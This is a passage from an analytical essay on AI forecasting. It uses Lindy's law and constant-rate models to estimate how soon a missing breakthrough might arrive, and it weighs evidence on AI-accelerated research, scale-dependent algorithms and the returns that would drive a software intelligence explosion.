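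So he needs to know how long it takes to find an idea as important as the transformer, or at most one as important as deep learning. He estimates this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. He applies it to the period without a comparable advance.

The rule follows from assuming that we live at a random point in the gap between two such advances. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, the gap will last more than s further years only if those t years make up less than t/(t + s) of the whole. The chance of that is

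P(wait > s) = t/(t + s)

Nine years after the transformer, the chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important idea is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance that one arrives within three years. For an idea as important as deep learning, the elapsed time is 16 years, so the median wait is another 16, with a 25% chance that one arrives within a little over five. Alexander points out that many people expect AGI to take about three to five years if language models are enough.

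The formula also gives a 10% chance that the wait will last more than 81 years. The breakthrough view should therefore make a forecast much wider, but still leave a good deal of probability on the next few years.

### What the estimate assumes

Under Lindy's law, the chance of a discovery in the coming year falls the longer we wait, from 10% now to about 5% after nine more years without one. This makes sense if a long wait is a sign that the idea is hard to find. Breakthroughs may instead arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of at least one within s years is then 1 − e^(−s/9), and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−s/9)·(1 + s/9).

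| Years from now | Lindy's law | Constant rate, one needed | Constant rate, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 28% | 4% |
| 9 | 50% | 63% | 26% |
| 18 | 67% | 86% | 59% |
| 36 | 80% | 98% | 91% |

The two models give similar probabilities for the next three years and differ mostly in the probability of a very long wait. In the short run, the number of missing ideas matters much more than the choice of model. Demis Hassabis gave roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are missing, but on these figures the chance of two ideas arriving within three years is about a sixth of the chance of one.

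In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, made a rough guess that there was about an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, once developers had scaled it up and refined it. His examples were models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and models that keep learning while people use them. At that rate, the chance of at least one such breakthrough in five years is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. Lindy's law gives 36% for the same period, but the agreement is partly luck, because Kokotajlo had a more specific event in mind.

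The nine-year figure assumes that the transformer was the last advance that counts. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. If reasoning training was as important as the transformer, only about two years have passed, and Lindy's law gives an even chance of another such advance within two more. The same rule can therefore give a median of two, nine or sixteen years. Choosing between them requires knowing how big the missing idea is.

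We might also fail to notice the idea that critics are waiting for, which may already be in a paper that few people have read. In 2017 the transformer looked like a better way to translate, and it took years of scaling to show how much more it could do.

Ideas could also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. He therefore calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait. This claim seems too strong, because extra researchers help only if they work on the right problem. A reader of Steven Byrnes made a similar objection, pointing out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its learning algorithm. Another reader replied that experiments at the right scale had only just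 become affordable. By his estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030.

A new idea also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. A company that believed in a new idea in 2030 could give it enormous amounts of compute immediately. Yet reasoning training took two years to get from the Self-Taught Reasoner, published in 2022, to OpenAI's o1-preview, even though large computers already existed. A two-year delay would move Alexander's 25% point from three years to five.

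Suppose a forecaster gives a made-up 60% chance of general reasoning within five years if nothing is missing. If one idea is missing and takes two years to develop, Lindy's law gives a 25% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should then say about 43%. Someone certain of the breakthrough view should still say 25%, unless they also have reason to expect that several ideas are missing or that this one is unusually hard to find.

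### Whether a new paradigm would continue the old trend

Alexander makes a further claim that would let forecasters avoid most of these difficulties. He says that new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue after an older method stopped turning compute into results efficiently. While language models still improve with scale, the leading companies have little reason to gamble on anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have. Progress would then resume where it left off, at the same rate. If he is right, a forecaster who extends the trend will be about right, even if the cumulative view is wrong about where the progress comes from.

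This claim is in tension with his use of Lindy's law. If companies look for a replacement only when they need one, the best-funded researchers have hardly looked in the nine years since the transformer, so those years are weak evidence about how hard a replacement is to find.

The arrival of reasoning models offers a partial test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, including straight lines and curves that bend upwards, and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. The latest paradigm thus seems to have steepened the trend instead of merely continuing it. If this one case is typical, Alexander's rule would predict too little progress after a breakthrough.

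Byrnes expects a far more abrupt change. He thinks a brain-like system will replace language models, and that it will look irrelevant until shortly before it overtakes people. He guesses that once such a system is clearly relevant to AGI, developers will need at most about 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, the equivalent figure in *AI 2027* is in the millions. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

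He bases this on a difference in how the two kinds of system would learn. Language models easily reach roughly human knowledge by imitating human text, but then have trouble going further. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go through self-play. Most of the research would be over before the system could do anything impressive, and whatever took it to human level would also take it beyond that level. Developers could then enlarge it, speed it up and copy it.

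One objection is that developers could do all of this earlier. A million fast copies of a half-finished design might be useful well before the design was complete, and performance would then rise gradually. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that takes years to remove but still allows impressive results in the meantime, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is weak evidence for his forecast, since nobody has built such a system and its bottlenecks would be hard to guess in advance.

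If Byrnes is right, forecasters who extrapolate trend lines will first overestimate what language models can do, and later greatly underestimate what the new system can do. Benchmark scores would give little warning, because the new system would score badly until near the end of its development.

### Ideas that look weak in small experiments

The rate of discovery could also depend on how much compute researchers have. Some improvements, like the transformer, save more compute at larger scales. Suppose a new architecture is only half as efficient as the existing one at 10¹⁸ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It would match the existing one at 10¹⁹ operations and be 32 times as efficient at 10²⁴. A researcher who could test it only at 10¹⁸ operations would reasonably reject it.

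Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction. Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." It adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Developers therefore need large, expensive experiments to find out which ideas work, and without them even a clever researcher may not recognize a breakthrough in their own results.

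*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI might develop, describes pools of new ideas that become available as computing budgets grow. Larger budgets also make the ideas easier to recognize. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and somebody would surely notice.

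On this view, the rate of breakthroughs depends more on growth in compute than on the passage of time. If that growth slows from around 2030, as Benjamin Todd expects, discoveries should slow too, and a constant rate of one every nine years would be too optimistic. Forethought estimates from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled only every thirteen months if developers had kept their training runs at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer. However, a pool of discoveries that nobody has reached yet could be much richer or poorer than the earlier ones, so a forecast based on the past rate may be too high or too low.

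### AI systems as researchers

Alexander also expects AI to speed up the search, and it already does a good deal of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. Results varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI still considers humans central to the work.

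Researchers chose to hand these tasks to the agents, so a higher score means people have more help testing their ideas. It doesn't show that the agents have good ideas of their own.

METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, allows a rough estimate of how much help this is. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

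1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed-up has to be the square of the gain in methods, or about four to nine times.
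3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about twelvefold. The starting point is less certain than the arithmetic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the doubling falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and that METR only tentatively credits AI with 80% of the current acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

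Suppose methods do now improve 2.5 times as fast, and breakthroughs speed up by the same factor. Breakthroughs would then come every 3.6 years instead of every nine, and the chance of one within three years would rise from 28% to 57%. If AI speeds up only refinements, the chance stays at 28%. A forecast on the breakthrough view therefore depends heavily on whether AI can contribute new ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It aims to measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, apart from how well it codes. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight research tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single graphics processor. The standard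 for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it would need ten hours of computing to match what the experts achieved in 23. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing they used, has kept doubling about every fifteen months, with no clear acceleration.

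Jaffe and Sherburn then had a model compare 540 of the AI systems' submissions with the published literature and sort them by novelty. A submission counted as "Tuned" if it adjusted a known recipe, "Composed" if it combined published parts in a new way, "Modified" if it changed the structure of a part, and "Invented" if it had a part that wasn't in the literature. None of the submissions was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

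This is weaker support than it looks for the view that AI produces refinements and people produce ideas, because the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Hardly anyone invents a new method in 40 hours of computing, especially on a task that rewards a higher score by any legitimate means. Much of the transformer was also a new combination of published parts. If combinations can be breakthroughs, a researcher who only combines existing methods might still find one, and AI can try a great many combinations.

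The harder part of research may be choosing what to work on. TasteVal doesn't test this, because it gives every model the problem and a reliable way to score its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Anthropic tested a different kind of judgement, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checking how often a model chose the proposal the benchmark rates as better. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time at its highest setting, compared with 50% for guessing and Anthropic's estimate of 77% for human researchers. Researchers' first opinions of such proposals, before discussion and filtering, agreed only 53% of the time, so it is hard to know how much this test reveals about taste.

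Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm only as a search engine would, and he had compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved. The comparison has supported his view less well since November, when, according to Faisal, Levent Alpöge completed a proof working with Claude. Still, a proof can be checked as soon as it exists, whereas a new learning algorithm may look worthless until someone has run it with a lot of compute.

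Forecast dates for superintelligence move earlier if judgement of every kind is improving as fast as TasteVal suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of improvement into a forecasting model with Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters. The median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that choosing good problems improves as quickly as designing experiments, which their study leaves open.

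### Bottlenecks in compute and data

Some forecasters go further and expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips. Whether this happens depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling the total research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the pace of research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates at r = 1.6, where each doubling takes 23% less time than the one before, and slows at r = 0.8, where each takes 19% more.

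Epoch AI's newsletter reports that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many rest on the older figure of 3× a year for software progress, and replacing it with 10× would roughly double r. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from using an old invention at larger scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that holding training compute constant might halve r, and says this could "very plausibly" block an explosion. The two corrections might roughly cancel, leaving r about as uncertain as before. The newsletter leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a single year.

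*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that research becomes self-accelerating if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index makes research more than 15% more productive. That is roughly the gain Anthropic would have needed from moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. A rough calculation puts recent gains below that. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better choice of experiments should also count, and that including it would meet the condition over most of the plausible range. That conclusion holds only if AI runs all of the research. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the condition is met in fewer cases, and in none once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

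Data may be a stricter limit, because today's models need many examples of everything they learn. Forethought's author thinks automated researchers will get around this by finding an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. They could develop it inside a data centre, since learning algorithms tend to work far beyond the area they were designed for. The transformer, for example, was built for text but also works on sound and images. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will make the breakthrough that Chollet and Patel say is missing. Anyone who doubts that AI can make it has no reason to accept the forecast.

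Data quality is a separate problem. Developers now improve it partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work and by building practice environments from real software. Once models are better than the experts, AI will have to create better examples than any that exist. This should slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. For example, if three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months.

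The same author describes another problem, which he calls a "paradigm tax" and which mainly affects breakthroughs. Models understand the transformer well because people have written a vast number of explanations and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't teach the next model much, because it learns slowly from small amounts of text. AI could therefore match people at improving the methods it inherited but be worse than them at using methods it invented. Developers can address this by generating large amounts of practice material, or avoid it by passing over promising new methods. Refinements to the transformer barely have this problem, so companies that automate their research may get many more of them before they get a new paradigm.
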